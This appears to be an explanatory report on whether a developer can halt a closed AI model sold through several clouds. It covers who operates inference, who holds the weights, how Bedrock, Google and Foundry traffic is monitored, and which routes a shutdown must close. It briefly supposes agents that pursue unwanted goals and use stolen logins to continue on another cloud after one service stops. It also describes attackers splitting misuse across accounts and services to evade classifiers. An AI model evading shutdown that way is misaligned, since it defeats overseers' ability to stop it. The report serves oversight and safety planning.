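# Closed AI models sold through several clouds: can the developer stop them all at once?

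## How one closed model is sold through several clouds

Training a large AI model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, produces a very long list of numbers called the weights. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model to answer requests, which is called inference. The developer, the company that trained the model and owns its weights, can publish them for anyone to download, or keep them and let customers send requests to a service over the internet. A model that customers can reach only through such a service is called a closed-weight model. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models in November 2026, and according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), customers can't download any of them.

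A model with closed weights can have several sellers. Anthropic sells Claude directly and through three partners, which are cloud companies that offer a developer's model to their own customers. The partners are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of them hyperscalers, the few companies that run data centres at global scale. A developer that wants to stop a model therefore has to get it stopped in several places, some of which belong to its competitors. This became a practical problem in June 2026, when two Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, were suspended worldwide.

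### What a cloud customer buys

Amazon's service is Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's is Microsoft Foundry. According to the software vendor Beam AI, Google's was Vertex AI until April 2026, when Google folded it into the larger Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. For customers, the three work alike. A customer's program sends a request to an address at the cloud company, and servers in a data centre run the model and return the answer. The customer never holds the model's weights. The bill depends on the number of tokens (fragments of words) that go in and come out. Business Today's *Sundar Pichai welcomes Mark Zuckerberg's Meta AI models to Google Cloud* says the appeal of Model Garden, the catalogue on Google's platform, is that businesses can connect a model to their own software without managing the underlying machinery.

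By Amazon's count, Bedrock passed 300,000 active customers in October 2026, according to Valora Analitik's *AWS amplía su alianza con OpenAI y presenta el modelo Ergo* (2026).

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports SpaceXAI Grok 4.6 with Cross Region Inferencing* (2026) describes two settings for Grok, a model developed by SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). One spreads requests over several of Amazon's regions in the United States, and the other uses Bedrock's capacity around the world. Stopping Grok on Amazon alone therefore means stopping it in many data centres.

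A partner can also sell one model by more than one route. When Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offered it on both Bedrock and the Claude Platform on AWS (AWS, 2026). Anthropic operates the Claude Platform on AWS, and Amazon handles billing and sign-in. According to Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026), since 2 December 2026 AWS has also offered Claude models on machines that it installs and operates inside a customer's own data centre. The customer supplies the space and power.

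Some sellers are resellers, which here means that they pass requests on to a developer or partner and hold no weights. Oracle, a smaller cloud company, has offered Google's Gemini models since August 2025, but TechRadar's *Oracle can now sell Gemini models following major Google Cloud deal* notes that the models still run on Google's servers. If Google switched Gemini off, Oracle could no longer offer it.

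### Who sells which models

By early December 2026 the main closed models were on offer as follows.

| Model and developer | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No offer known |
| GPT (OpenAI) | Yes, since June 2026 | Invite-only preview, since October 2026 | Yes | Purchase with Oracle credits, announced June 2026 |
| Gemini (Google) | No | Google's own model | No | Yes, on Google's servers |
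| Grok (SpaceXAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Claude is the more widely sold of the two models that matter most here. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* lists Fable 5.2, Anthropic's top model since 9 November, as on sale from Anthropic and all three hyperscalers. Microsoft (2026) announced it for Foundry on the day of its release. In June, Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, announced the earlier Fable 5 for Google's platform on the same day that AWS announced it. Developers and partners can evidently coordinate a launch to the day, but they know a launch date beforehand and would have no such notice of an emergency.

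For years, OpenAI's models were sold mainly through Microsoft's cloud. Amazon announced them for Bedrock on 28 April 2026, one day after OpenAI and Microsoft amended their agreement to allow sales through any cloud. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 became generally available there on 1 June (AWS, *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available*, 2026), and the GPT-5.6 family followed on 9 July (Amazon, 2026). Microsoft was still among the first to get the next generation. *GPT-6 Astra* (Sweetman and Moneypenny, 2026) announced that model for a limited programme in Microsoft's Foundry on 3 September.

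On 21 October 2026, Google Cloud opened an invite-only preview of three OpenAI models. *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud's Model Garden in Limited Preview* (EconoTimes, 2026) says approved customers could use them for development and internal trials, but not in production. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*, reported the same day that OpenAI was now reaching customers of all three big American clouds, with general availability on Google planned within weeks. No announcement of general availability seems to have followed by early December. For a business that depends on GPT in its daily work, Microsoft and Amazon are still the only relevant hyperscalers.

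Oracle's deal with OpenAI looks like a billing arrangement. OpenAI (2026) said in June that Oracle's customers would be able to spend their prepaid Oracle credits on OpenAI's models "in the coming weeks", and Oracle described this as a simpler way to buy them. It is unclear whether sales have begun.

Gemini is the exception among the big models because Google, its developer, seems to be the only hyperscaler that sells it. Google says it is the only hyperscaler to offer Gemini, Claude and GPT together, and *Google Cloud extinde gama de modele AI disponibile* (Teodoreanu, 2026) repeats the claim. Amazon and Microsoft both sell Claude and GPT, so the claim can be true only if neither sells Gemini. Google therefore has far fewer outside companies to contact if it wants Gemini stopped.

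Grok, by contrast, is sold through four clouds. Version 4.6 is on Bedrock, in Microsoft's catalogue, as Microsoft's *Grok 4.6* shows, and on Google's platform, where it became generally available on 18 September, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Oracle has the older Grok 4.1, which it announced in *OCI Generative AI adds xAI model*. Meta has begun to offer its models through other companies' clouds too. NDTV's *Sundar Pichai Welcomes Mark Zuckerberg's AI Models To Google Cloud* reports that three of its Muse models joined Google's catalogue on 9 November.

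### Why developers sell through their rivals

Price explains little of why customers buy a model through a cloud provider. AWS says GPT-5.5 costs the same on Bedrock as it does from OpenAI. Customers mostly save paperwork. Large companies often commit in advance to spending a certain amount with a cloud provider, and models bought through that provider count toward the commitment. Help Net Security's *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (2026) notes that OpenAI usage on Google's platform appears on the ordinary Google Cloud invoice and reduces the customer's existing commitment. Microsoft argues that most corporate AI projects stall over procurement, governance, networking and data, and seldom over the quality of the model. Microsoft has a commercial interest in that argument, but Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, gave Fried a similar reason for offering OpenAI's models on Bedrock: customers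 wanted them where their applications and data already were.

The cloud companies gain too. They keep customers who might otherwise leave for a rival's catalogue, and they earn money from storage and security whichever model the customer picks.

Developers also get computing capacity from the hyperscalers, because they need more chips than they own. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to Enterprise DNA. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reports that OpenAI plans to spend $250 billion on Azure and to use two gigawatts' worth of Amazon's Trainium chips, with a planned Amazon investment of $50 billion in return. SpaceXAI said in 2025 that it would train and run Grok on Oracle's machines as well as sell it there (Oracle, 2025).

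To stop a model on a cloud, the developer has to ask the cloud company. That company is often also the developer's chip supplier and one of its shareholders, and it earns money for as long as the model runs.

### What it means to stop a model

"Stopping" a model can mean four different things, and they differ in how much they leave behind.

The mildest way to stop a model is to refuse new requests. Anyone who calls the model gets an error message, but the weights stay loaded. Accepting requests again restores the service.

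Ending running requests goes further than refusing new ones, because it also stops answers already under way. Fable 5.2 can produce up to 128,000 tokens in one answer, according to TecAdmin, which would take about 21 minutes at an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second. An agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly and lets it use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, between calls. Business Today reports that Anthropic had Fable 5.2 coordinate more than 1,000 agents over eight days to build a prototype operating system. An agent must make a new request for each step of its reasoning, so refusing new requests halts it at the next step. However, any script it has already started on another machine keeps running.

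Unloading the weights clears them from the inference servers' memory. The model then cannot answer anyone until an operator reloads it from storage.

Deletion also removes the stored copies, including backups. A partner that has deleted its copies needs a new one from the developer before it can resume.

An operator suspends a model by refusing requests while leaving the weights in place, whether or not it also cuts off answers in progress. To remove the model, the operator must both unload the weights and delete the stored copies. A suspension will probably satisfy a developer worried about current misuse. If the developer no longer trusts the partner, or fears that someone may steal the weights, only a removal helps. A removal is much harder to verify from a distance because no one outside the building can see a forgotten backup, whereas any customer who tries a suspended model sees an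 error message.

"At once" is just as vague. It may mean seconds if a central switch exists and works. Hours are more realistic where staff at several companies have to receive a message, verify it and act on it. If a contract provides for notice, or customers get time to move their work elsewhere, the stop takes days. Whether a delay is too long depends on what the model can do in the meantime. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) claims that in tests before the release of Fable 5.2, the models took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. A delay of a day and a half at one partner would be long enough for a project of that size.

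"Model" also needs defining, because two products can share one set of weights. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 do, but Anthropic puts strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable and gives only vetted organisations access to Mythos. Stopping Fable may be enough if the problem is in the safeguards, but both products have to stop if the problem is in how the model itself behaves. The developer therefore has to bring about one of the four kinds of stop, for one set of weights, within a stated time, in every service that runs it.

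### Why one remaining service matters

Most withdrawals can happen at different times on different clouds without harm. For example, Anthropic has promised not to retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, and if one cloud kept offering it for a week after the eventual retirement date, that would do little harm.

However, when the model itself acts harmfully, for instance when its agents pursue something that neither the customer nor the developer wants, the cause is in the weights, so every service that runs them has the same fault. If one service closes, agents on the others can continue. An agent on the closed service could in principle continue too, if it had obtained login details for another.

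Similarly, people who use the model to carry out an attack can continue if they have accounts at two clouds and only one cuts them off. The switch can be automatic, because programmers routinely set up software to try a second provider when the first returns an error. Restricting the most dangerous models to vetted customers lowers this risk, but those models are also available through several outlets. ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026) reports that OpenAI is giving eligible customers early access to GPT-6.2 Cyber, which it built for security work, through its own programming interface, its coding tool Codex and Amazon Bedrock.

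A government order adds a legal reason to stop a model everywhere, because a developer that has stopped it in only four of five places may still be in breach.

Selling a model through more services also makes it less likely that all of them will stop on time. Suppose a model runs behind five services, and each has a 95 per cent chance of stopping within an hour, independently of the others. The chance that all five do is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real failures would not be independent, but the model is never fully stopped until the slowest service stops.

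Stopping one model completely may only inconvenience an attacker if rival models are about as good at the task. An attacker who loses Claude can switch to GPT or Grok, often in the same cloud catalogue and on the same invoice. A complete stop is more useful when the stopped model was well ahead of the others, or when the model itself is the danger.

A complete stop also cuts off every customer who was doing nothing wrong. Closing only the attacker's accounts would do far less harm, but someone has to be able to identify them. That depends on who runs the servers and who can see what passes through them.

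## Who runs the servers and who can see the traffic

Anthropic's partners sell Claude under two arrangements. In partner-operated hosting, the partner holds a copy of the weights and runs the inference servers. In developer-operated hosting, Anthropic runs the servers, even if they are in the partner's data centre and the partner bills the customer. Customers can choose between the two on Amazon's and Google's clouds. They may barely notice the difference, but it matters a lot to a developer that wants to stop a model, because the company that runs the servers can refuse a request without asking anyone.

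### Amazon Bedrock

Bedrock is partner-operated, and Amazon seems to have described its inner workings in more detail than Google or Microsoft has. After a developer delivers a model to AWS, AWS makes a "deep copy" of the developer's inference and training software and puts it into a Model Deployment Account, according to AWS's *Data protection*. An account on Amazon's cloud is a closed-off set of servers, storage and permissions that nobody can view or change without credentials. AWS keeps one deployment account per developer in every region (a group of data centres in one area) where Bedrock is available. The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the developers have no access to them.

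AWS mentions only software in this passage, but the copy could not answer requests without the model's weights, so it almost certainly includes them. Programmers use "deep copy" for a duplicate that shares nothing with the original. If AWS means that, Amazon's copy would still work even if Anthropic deleted every file it owns. AWS launched Fable 5 on Bedrock in two regions, Northern Virginia and Stockholm, so two deployment accounts should have held a copy from the first day.

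AWS decides which requests Bedrock accepts. It checks each customer's identity and sets quotas on how many requests they can send, so a quota of zero would amount to a suspension. AWS can also block a single model for a single customer. According to AWS's *Data retention*, if a customer's data settings do not meet a model's requirements, Bedrock lists the model as unavailable and returns an error when the customer sends it a request. AWS also reserves the right to suspend customers who break the rules or do not reply to its questions.

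Anthropic can do very little on Bedrock by itself. It can withhold future models or set conditions before delivering them. Once AWS has its copy of a model, Anthropic cannot log in, unload the weights or delete them. It probably cannot change the safeguards by itself either. Fable 5 redirects harmful prompts about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. If Anthropic found a gap in that filter, it would presumably have to send AWS a new version and wait for AWS to install it.

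### Claude Platform on AWS

AWS opened the Claude Platform on AWS on 11 May 2026 (AWS, 2026). According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, Anthropic runs the inference stack. A gateway on Amazon's side receives the request, obtains a signed token that vouches for the customer, and forwards the token to Anthropic, whose servers produce the answer. Anthropic also sets the quotas and is the data processor, the term in European privacy law for a company that handles personal data on a customer's behalf.

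Anthropic runs inference on AWS infrastructure for workspaces that customers have created since 18 September 2026, and may also use machines elsewhere for older ones. AWS nevertheless tells customers that their data is processed outside its "security boundary". That boundary seems to depend on who controls a machine, not on whose building it is in.

Anthropic can therefore stop a model on this service alone. AWS could presumably block new requests too, since they come through its gateway, but that might not end work already under way. Anthropic's agent sessions on the platform can run for up to six hours without input before the customer has to sign in again. If AWS closed the gateway and Anthropic did nothing, a session that had just begun might continue for most of those six hours.

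The platform runs on a pool of machines separate from those used by Bedrock and by Anthropic's direct service. Anthropic tells customers that they can run work on several of these services and switch between them when one fails, so during an emergency stop, traffic could move from whichever service closed first to those still open.

### Claude on Google Cloud

Google sells both arrangements under almost the same name, as "Claude Models (Google managed)" and "Claude Models (Anthropic managed)".

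Google operates the Google-managed service. According to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, Google governs how the service handles data, sets the quotas and chooses each model's retirement date, which can differ from Anthropic's own. The guide lists four older models, including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Haiku 3.5, that are missing from Anthropic's list for the Claude Platform on AWS. The comparison is imperfect because the AWS service opened only in May and may never have offered them. But a partner that sets its own retirement dates can keep a model in service after the developer has retired it elsewhere.

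Google has not described where the model weights are stored in nearly as much detail as Amazon has. Requests to the "global" address, which Google and Anthropic recommend, go to any region with free capacity, and customers cannot restrict models newer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a single region. Google must therefore keep the newer models ready in several places. Neither company's guide to the service explains whether Anthropic's staff can log in to the machines. Google advertises "in-boundary data processing" for the service, and Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* names Google as the data processor, which suggests that Anthropic's staff cannot.

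In the Anthropic-managed service, customers use Anthropic's own platform, with inference running on Google Cloud, and Google handles sign-in and billing. Google Cloud describes the option as access to "Anthropic's first-party platform features", so the arrangement looks much like the Claude Platform on AWS. Anthropic runs its own service on a partner's machines and can presumably stop it without the partner's help.

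### Claude in Microsoft Foundry

Microsoft does not host any Claude model the way Amazon does on Bedrock. In early 2026, Microsoft told customers that Anthropic hosted and managed Claude in Foundry and that Anthropic, "not Microsoft", processed the data. When Claude became generally available there in mid-2026, Microsoft added an option to run it on Azure, but Anthropic remained the operator.

According to Tech Wire Asia (2026), Azure machines receive the request and run the model under the Azure-hosted option, while Anthropic's infrastructure does both under the Anthropic-hosted option, and the data may leave Azure. Anthropic is the seller and operator in both cases. For the Azure-hosted option, Microsoft also names Anthropic as the "SLA provider", the company responsible to customers for the service's reliability.

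Anthropic can refuse requests in Foundry on its own authority. Its control over the weights is less certain in the Azure-hosted option because they sit on Microsoft's hardware. Neither company has said publicly whether Microsoft's technicians could copy the weights or restart a server that Anthropic had shut down. Encrypting the weights with a key that only Anthropic holds would reduce both risks.

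Many European customers dislike this arrangement. InfoQ's *Claude Reaches GA on Microsoft Foundry* (2026) quotes a consultant whose client, a large Dutch bank, forbids using Claude through Foundry. Part of the problem is that Microsoft offered no European data zone for Claude, so the model might process European prompts in the United States. Another of InfoQ's commenters objected to Anthropic's role as operator and found OpenAI's models "much easier to get approved" because Microsoft runs them. Cautious customers therefore often prefer the arrangement that gives the developer the least control.

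### OpenAI's models

According to InfoQ, Microsoft runs inference for OpenAI's models on Azure, and the data stays inside Azure. This fits Microsoft's general description of the pay-per-use models in its catalogue, for which it provides the servers and the endpoint and acts as data processor. It is unclear whether OpenAI's staff have any access to those servers. Microsoft also has a licence to OpenAI's technology, which gives it stronger rights than a normal partner has.

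Bedrock has one deployment account per developer and region, with no exception for OpenAI, so AWS should hold GPT as it holds Claude, in an account the developer cannot access. OpenAI therefore depends on the partner to stop its models on the two clouds where they are generally available. The operator of the invite-only preview on Google's platform is not publicly known.

### The arrangements compared

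Every entry in the table's last column is an inference. No company has published a list of who can refuse requests, but a server's operator always can.

| Service | Who runs inference | Where the weights lie | Who can log in | Can the developer refuse requests alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | AWS | Deployment account in each region | Bedrock team, not Anthropic | No |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS machines, for older workspaces possibly others | Anthropic; AWS's access not documented | Yes |
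| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google Cloud; details not documented | Not documented | Probably not |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Google Cloud | Not documented | Presumably yes |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Azure machines | Anthropic; Microsoft's access not documented | Yes |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted by Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic's infrastructure | Anthropic | Yes |
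| GPT on Azure | Microsoft | Azure | Not documented | Probably not |
| GPT on Bedrock | AWS | Deployment account in each region | Bedrock team, not OpenAI | No |
| GPT on Google Cloud (preview) | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented | Not documented |

### What a developer sees by default

A developer has to notice a problem before it can ask for a stop. Where Anthropic operates the service, it processes the prompts itself and can run its own checks. In Foundry, for example, automatic safeguards can pass suspicious content to Anthropic's Trust and Safety team, even when the model runs on Azure.

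On Bedrock, by contrast, developers cannot enter the accounts where their models are deployed, so they cannot see Bedrock's logs or its customers' prompts and answers. AWS told customers the same in *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, and added that no human had access to their data.

AWS used only software to look for abuse. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described the method in early June 2026. Programs called classifiers checked each prompt and answer, labeled any harm by type, such as incitement to violence, and attached a level of confidence. AWS then looked for recurring patterns in these labels. It could share the resulting figures with developers, but not the text behind them. Anthropic might have learned from such figures that attempts to misuse Claude on Bedrock were increasing. But it could not have read any of those attempts to find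 out whether the fault lay in a safeguard or in the model itself, and therefore which products needed to stop.

### The data-sharing rule for Fable 5

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required Bedrock customers to switch on a setting called "provider_data_share" before using its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The setting let AWS pass the customer's prompts and the models' answers to Anthropic, which required that they be kept for 30 days and be open to human review. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) notes that the two models could not be used with any other setting. Customers who refused could keep using Opus 4.8 and older models on the old terms.

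Anthropic set the data retention rule, which also applied on the other clouds. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, it overrode existing agreements on zero data retention, under which nobody keeps a customer's prompts or answers once the request is complete. Little changed for consumer subscribers because Anthropic already kept their data.

Anthropic's reason was that some misuse can't be detected from any single exchange. For example, an attacker might ask in one session how a certain type of server handles logins, ask in another for a script that tests many servers for a known flaw, and use a different account to ask for help making a program run unnoticed. A system administrator might ask any of these questions. A classifier that checks each request separately, without storing it, would probably allow all three, but a system that keeps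 earlier requests can connect them.

Anthropic described the problem more fully in September, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. It had seen attempted misuse ranging from fraud to sophisticated cyberattacks, some of which could involve agents acting destructively on their own. In some cases the attackers had stolen a business customer's login details. Each request made with a stolen login looks legitimate, and usually the only sign of the theft is a change from the customer's normal behaviour. The monitor needs a record of that normal behaviour to detect the change.

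The argument is sound, though limited, and it applies especially to a model sold through several clouds, because an attacker can spread the work over services as easily as over accounts. Only a company that receives the traffic from all of them can match the pieces, and the developer is the obvious company to do this. However, Anthropic chose the 30-day period and has published no figures on how much misuse it would miss with a shorter one.

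### The objection

Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher at Securosis, argued that the rule removed the reason for using Bedrock. Companies had chosen it because Amazon stood between them and the developer as a neutral party. Without that separation, he wrote, Bedrock was "first-party Anthropic, with fewer features".

His practical objection was that Anthropic now became a sub-processor, another company with access to the customer's data, so customers would have to amend contracts, update their records and reconsider their legal basis for each use. InfoQ found the same worry among hospitals and other health businesses. American law requires a special contract with any company that handles patient data, and many of these businesses had one with AWS but not with Anthropic. A German practitioner wrote on Reddit that the rule would be a "deal breaker".

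Farris also pointed out that Anthropic, as an American company, falls under the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that a company holds abroad. Amazon's European customers already had this exposure because Amazon is American too, but the rule gave the authorities a second company to ask for data.

Even the location of the data was unclear. AWS warned at the end of its launch post that the data would leave its "data and security boundary". According to Anthropic's support article, the retained data was in the customer's AWS environment. Farris thought both could be true, if the data stayed on Amazon's storage while Anthropic's classifiers and reviewers read it there. AWS added to the confusion by telling customers, in a short notice published the same day, that Bedrock "keeps your data within AWS infrastructure".

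AWS's rollout of the setting made matters worse. The setting appeared together with the models, without advance notice to security teams. Bedrock's control panel had no button for it, and anyone with the right key could turn on sharing for a whole account with a single command. Companies could use an AWS rule to block the command, but Farris says AWS published the instructions only after the launch. AWS also logged the commands separately from the rest of Bedrock's activity, so existing alarms would miss them.

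These launch failures were easy to fix, but the underlying conflict was harder to resolve because the traffic Anthropic wanted to inspect included material that banks and hospitals had promised not to show to anyone else. Three days after the launch, AWS reported that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models because of an unrelated government order.

### What changed after June

By the time Fable 5.1 came out, about twelve weeks after Fable 5, Amazon had taken over the reviewing. Under the new setting, "aws_review", AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days and its staff may review them, but nothing has to go to Anthropic. In its November documentation, AWS called the old setting "legacy" and stated that Bedrock does not share content with developers "today". Customers who had already accepted the old setting did not need to change anything. It is unclear whether any prompts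 reached Anthropic through Bedrock before the change.

AWS ranks the settings from strict to permissive, and each model has a strictest setting at which it works. Opus 4.8 works at "none", the strictest, under which AWS stores nothing. Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 require "aws_review" or a more permissive setting. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* stated in November that software checks all the stored Fable traffic and that people may look only at what a classifier has flagged.

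For OpenAI's closed models, AWS stores only flagged traffic, again for up to 30 days and without sharing it. This protects customers' privacy better, but it loses most of the benefit that Anthropic claimed for retention. If an attacker splits a task into requests so small that none is flagged, AWS has no record of them to examine later.

Under the new rule, the data stays with Amazon. This met most of Farris's objection but left Anthropic without the view of Bedrock traffic it had wanted. If an attacker splits a project between Bedrock and Anthropic's own platform, each company can study only the half on its service. Anthropic would have to learn of a problem on Bedrock from Amazon, and neither company has published how quickly or in what form Amazon would report it.

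Some customers are exempt even from Amazon's review. Those that qualify for the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme can use the Fable models on Bedrock with zero retention until 31 December 2026. AWS decides exemptions for each account and model, in coordination with the developer. Until the exemption ends, nobody can search these customers' past traffic for slow or scattered misuse. Safeguards that act immediately on each request still apply.

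The programme is meant to replace the exemption with a compromise. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers and all three partners. Customers will be able to store their activity data in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with keys they control. Automated systems will check a rolling window of that data for signs of cyberattacks, stolen logins or work on biological weapons. Warnings will go directly to the customer, whose staff will investigate, and nobody at Anthropic will have to read the data. One bank that Anthropic quotes, evidently Wells Fargo, says it will keep custody of the data "while Anthropic operates the detection".

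Sending warnings to the customer should work well when a thief uses a bank's login, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It would work less well if the customer's own staff were responsible and also received the warnings. Anthropic limits this risk by admitting only eligible organisations. A warning might also concern the model more than any user, for instance if an agent began to act destructively without instruction. Anthropic would need to know quickly, because the same weights run everywhere. It is unclear from the announcement whether Anthropic receives a copy of each warning. In November, AWS still described customer-held storage and keys on Bedrock as plans.

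The same rules apply to some resellers. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, offers Fable 5.1 in its programming assistant, Copilot. Anthropic keeps the prompts and answers of Copilot users who choose that model, unless their employer has an exemption. GitHub sends exempt requests to a zero-retention address. Anthropic can therefore see more of what happens in Copilot, a product two steps away from it, than on Bedrock, where AWS serves Anthropic's model directly.

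### Anthropic's policy for models on other companies' clouds

Anthropic's policy *Covered Models* sets requirements for partner clouds. It covers models whose abilities create a higher risk if misused, including all the Fable and Mythos models since June. The same rules apply wherever a covered model is sold, including on Bedrock, Google's platform and Foundry. By default, prompts and answers must be kept for at least 30 days and checked by automated systems. Anthropic can withdraw an exemption, for example after misuse.

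Anthropic's policy requires data to be kept for "at least" 30 days, but AWS promises to keep it for "up to" 30 days, so AWS could delete data early without breaking its promise to customers. Anthropic also states that its "enforcement systems" apply to all traffic, including that of exempt customers. Anthropic cannot access the Bedrock servers or read the prompts there, so it presumably relies on AWS for enforcement. For the Google-managed service, Anthropic advises customers to keep 30 days of logs to investigate misuse themselves. The guide does not identify who reviews Fable traffic there.

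The Covered Models policy deals with retention, review and who may use a model. It has no procedure for stopping a model on a partner's cloud and sets no deadline for a partner to report a serious problem to Anthropic.

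## How a model is switched off across partners and resellers

No partner seems to have published a procedure for stopping a developer's model in an emergency. Amazon comes closest, because AWS documents how Bedrock grants access to models, routes requests between regions and retires old models. An emergency stop probably uses many of the same mechanisms. The table follows a stop request through Bedrock, up to a full removal, and separates what AWS has documented from what is only inferred.

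| Step | Public information about Bedrock |
|---|---|
| The developer's request arrives | AWS confirmed one such request, in June 2026 |
| AWS checks that the request is genuine and approves it | None; inferred |
| Bedrock refuses new requests | AWS documents several ways to deny access, but not which one it uses in an emergency |
| The refusal reaches every region and routing profile | AWS documents the regions and profiles, but not the order or the speed |
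| Running answers and batch jobs end | None for suspensions; inferred |
| Reserved capacity and fine-tuned versions stop | Partly documented, for routine retirement only |
| AWS unloads the weights and deletes its copies | None; inferred |

### The request and its approval

In June 2026, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "for all users in all regions", as Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5* reported. AWS's notice to customers, copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), said other models would keep working. The notice does not specify whether Anthropic also asked AWS to cut off answers in progress or delete anything.

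Before acting on a request to stop a model, a partner has to verify that the developer sent it. Otherwise, an attacker could cut off every Claude customer on Bedrock with one forged message. A careful partner would accept requests only from people on an agreed list, and would call back on a number it already had or check a digital signature. It would probably also want a second employee to approve the stop. These checks take minutes during office hours and possibly much longer at night. The partner's lawyers may also want to know whether the contract obliges it to comply. None of the three hyperscalers has described how it handles this stage.

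### Closing every route into Bedrock

After approving the request, AWS has to block the model everywhere a customer might call it on Bedrock. AWS's model card for Fable 5 lists three identifiers, which are the names a customer's program uses to call the model.

| Identifier | Regions where customers can use it | Where the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| anthropic.claude-fable-5 | Northern Virginia | In the same region |
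| us.anthropic.claude-fable-5 | Six, in the United States and Canada | In any region on a fixed list for that geography |
| global.anthropic.claude-fable-5 | 33 around the world | In any supported commercial region |

AWS's launch announcement also named Stockholm, but the card lists only the global identifier there. Bedrock also has two sets of web addresses: "bedrock-runtime", which accepts all three identifiers, and "bedrock-mantle", which accepts only the plain one. A block on just one set would leave the other open.

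The geographic and global identifiers refer to inference profiles, which are lists of regions where Bedrock can send requests. AWS's *Supported Regions and models for inference profiles* distinguishes the source region, where the request enters, from the destination region, where the model runs. A request that enters in Frankfurt under the global identifier might run in Ohio.

This routing could make a gradual shutdown less effective. AWS's *Unlock global AI inference scalability using new global cross-Region inference* explains that Bedrock monitors which regions have a model available and sends each global request to a suitable one. Customers want this because it keeps their software running when a region fails or runs out of capacity. But if AWS turned a model off one region at a time, the router would presumably send the traffic to the remaining regions. Customers using the global identifier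 might notice nothing until the last region stopped serving the model.

AWS could instead refuse requests at the source regions. It would have to do so in all of them at once, because a customer can switch source regions by changing one word in a program. According to AWS's *Request access to models*, subscribing to a model in one region also lets the customer request it in the others.

Blocking the underlying model everywhere looks safer than blocking the profiles, because it would not depend on finding every profile that includes the model. AWS's permission rules for customers suggest that it would work, since anyone who uses a profile also needs permission for the model itself. AWS's *Geographic cross-Region inference* warns customers that requests through a profile can fail if their own rules block even one destination region. AWS's internal controls may differ from these customer rules.

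AWS never changes the list of destination regions in a geographic profile, but it does add regions to global profiles, so a complete checklist for an emergency stop could later be missing a region. Bedrock may also run a request in a region the customer has never enabled. Customers therefore can't confirm a worldwide stop by checking only the regions they normally use.

A company that tries to block a model for its own staff can easily leave a way to reach it. For example, a rule that denies requests to Oregon doesn't block requests made under the global identifier, even if Bedrock runs them in Oregon, because those requests list their region as "unspecified". Deleting the company's agreement to use the model may not work either, because the next request can create the agreement again. AWS advises such companies to deny the model by name.

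The same problem would arise if AWS stopped a model by cancelling subscriptions. When an account first calls an outside developer's model, Bedrock sets up a subscription in the background, which can take up to 15 minutes. Requests may succeed during that time, so new accounts could still use the model briefly. Cancelling subscriptions would not work at all for OpenAI's models, because AWS doesn't sell them through its Marketplace, where these subscriptions are kept.

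AWS has other ways to switch off a model. When a customer's program queries a model's availability, Bedrock returns four separate results: whether there is an agreement, whether the account is authorised, whether it has an entitlement, and whether the region offers the model. AWS could presumably set any of the last three to "no", but it has not disclosed which one it changed in June.

A developer would need several tests to confirm that a model has been switched off, because one error message proves only that one route is closed. When Fable 5 came back in July, Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) covered an ordinary request, the global profile and the Mantle address separately. To confirm a stop, the developer would have to try the same routes from many regions.

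Routine retirements show that Bedrock can stop serving a model in some regions while still running it in others. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* lists the end date for Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model, as 10 September 2026 in eleven regions, 13 November in five more, and 27 November in central Canada. This eleven-week gap does no harm when a model is retired because it is old, but in an emergency AWS has to override the schedule in every region.

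### Work already under way

After AWS starts refusing new requests, Fable 5 can still be generating answers to earlier ones. AWS can either cut these answers off or let them finish (called "draining"). At the speed assumed earlier, the longest answer could take about 21 minutes.

Bedrock already cuts off some Fable 5 answers after the customer has received part of them, when the model's safety classifiers block them. AWS then charges for the tokens produced up to that point. AWS could presumably use a similar mechanism to end every running answer during a suspension, but it has not said whether it would.

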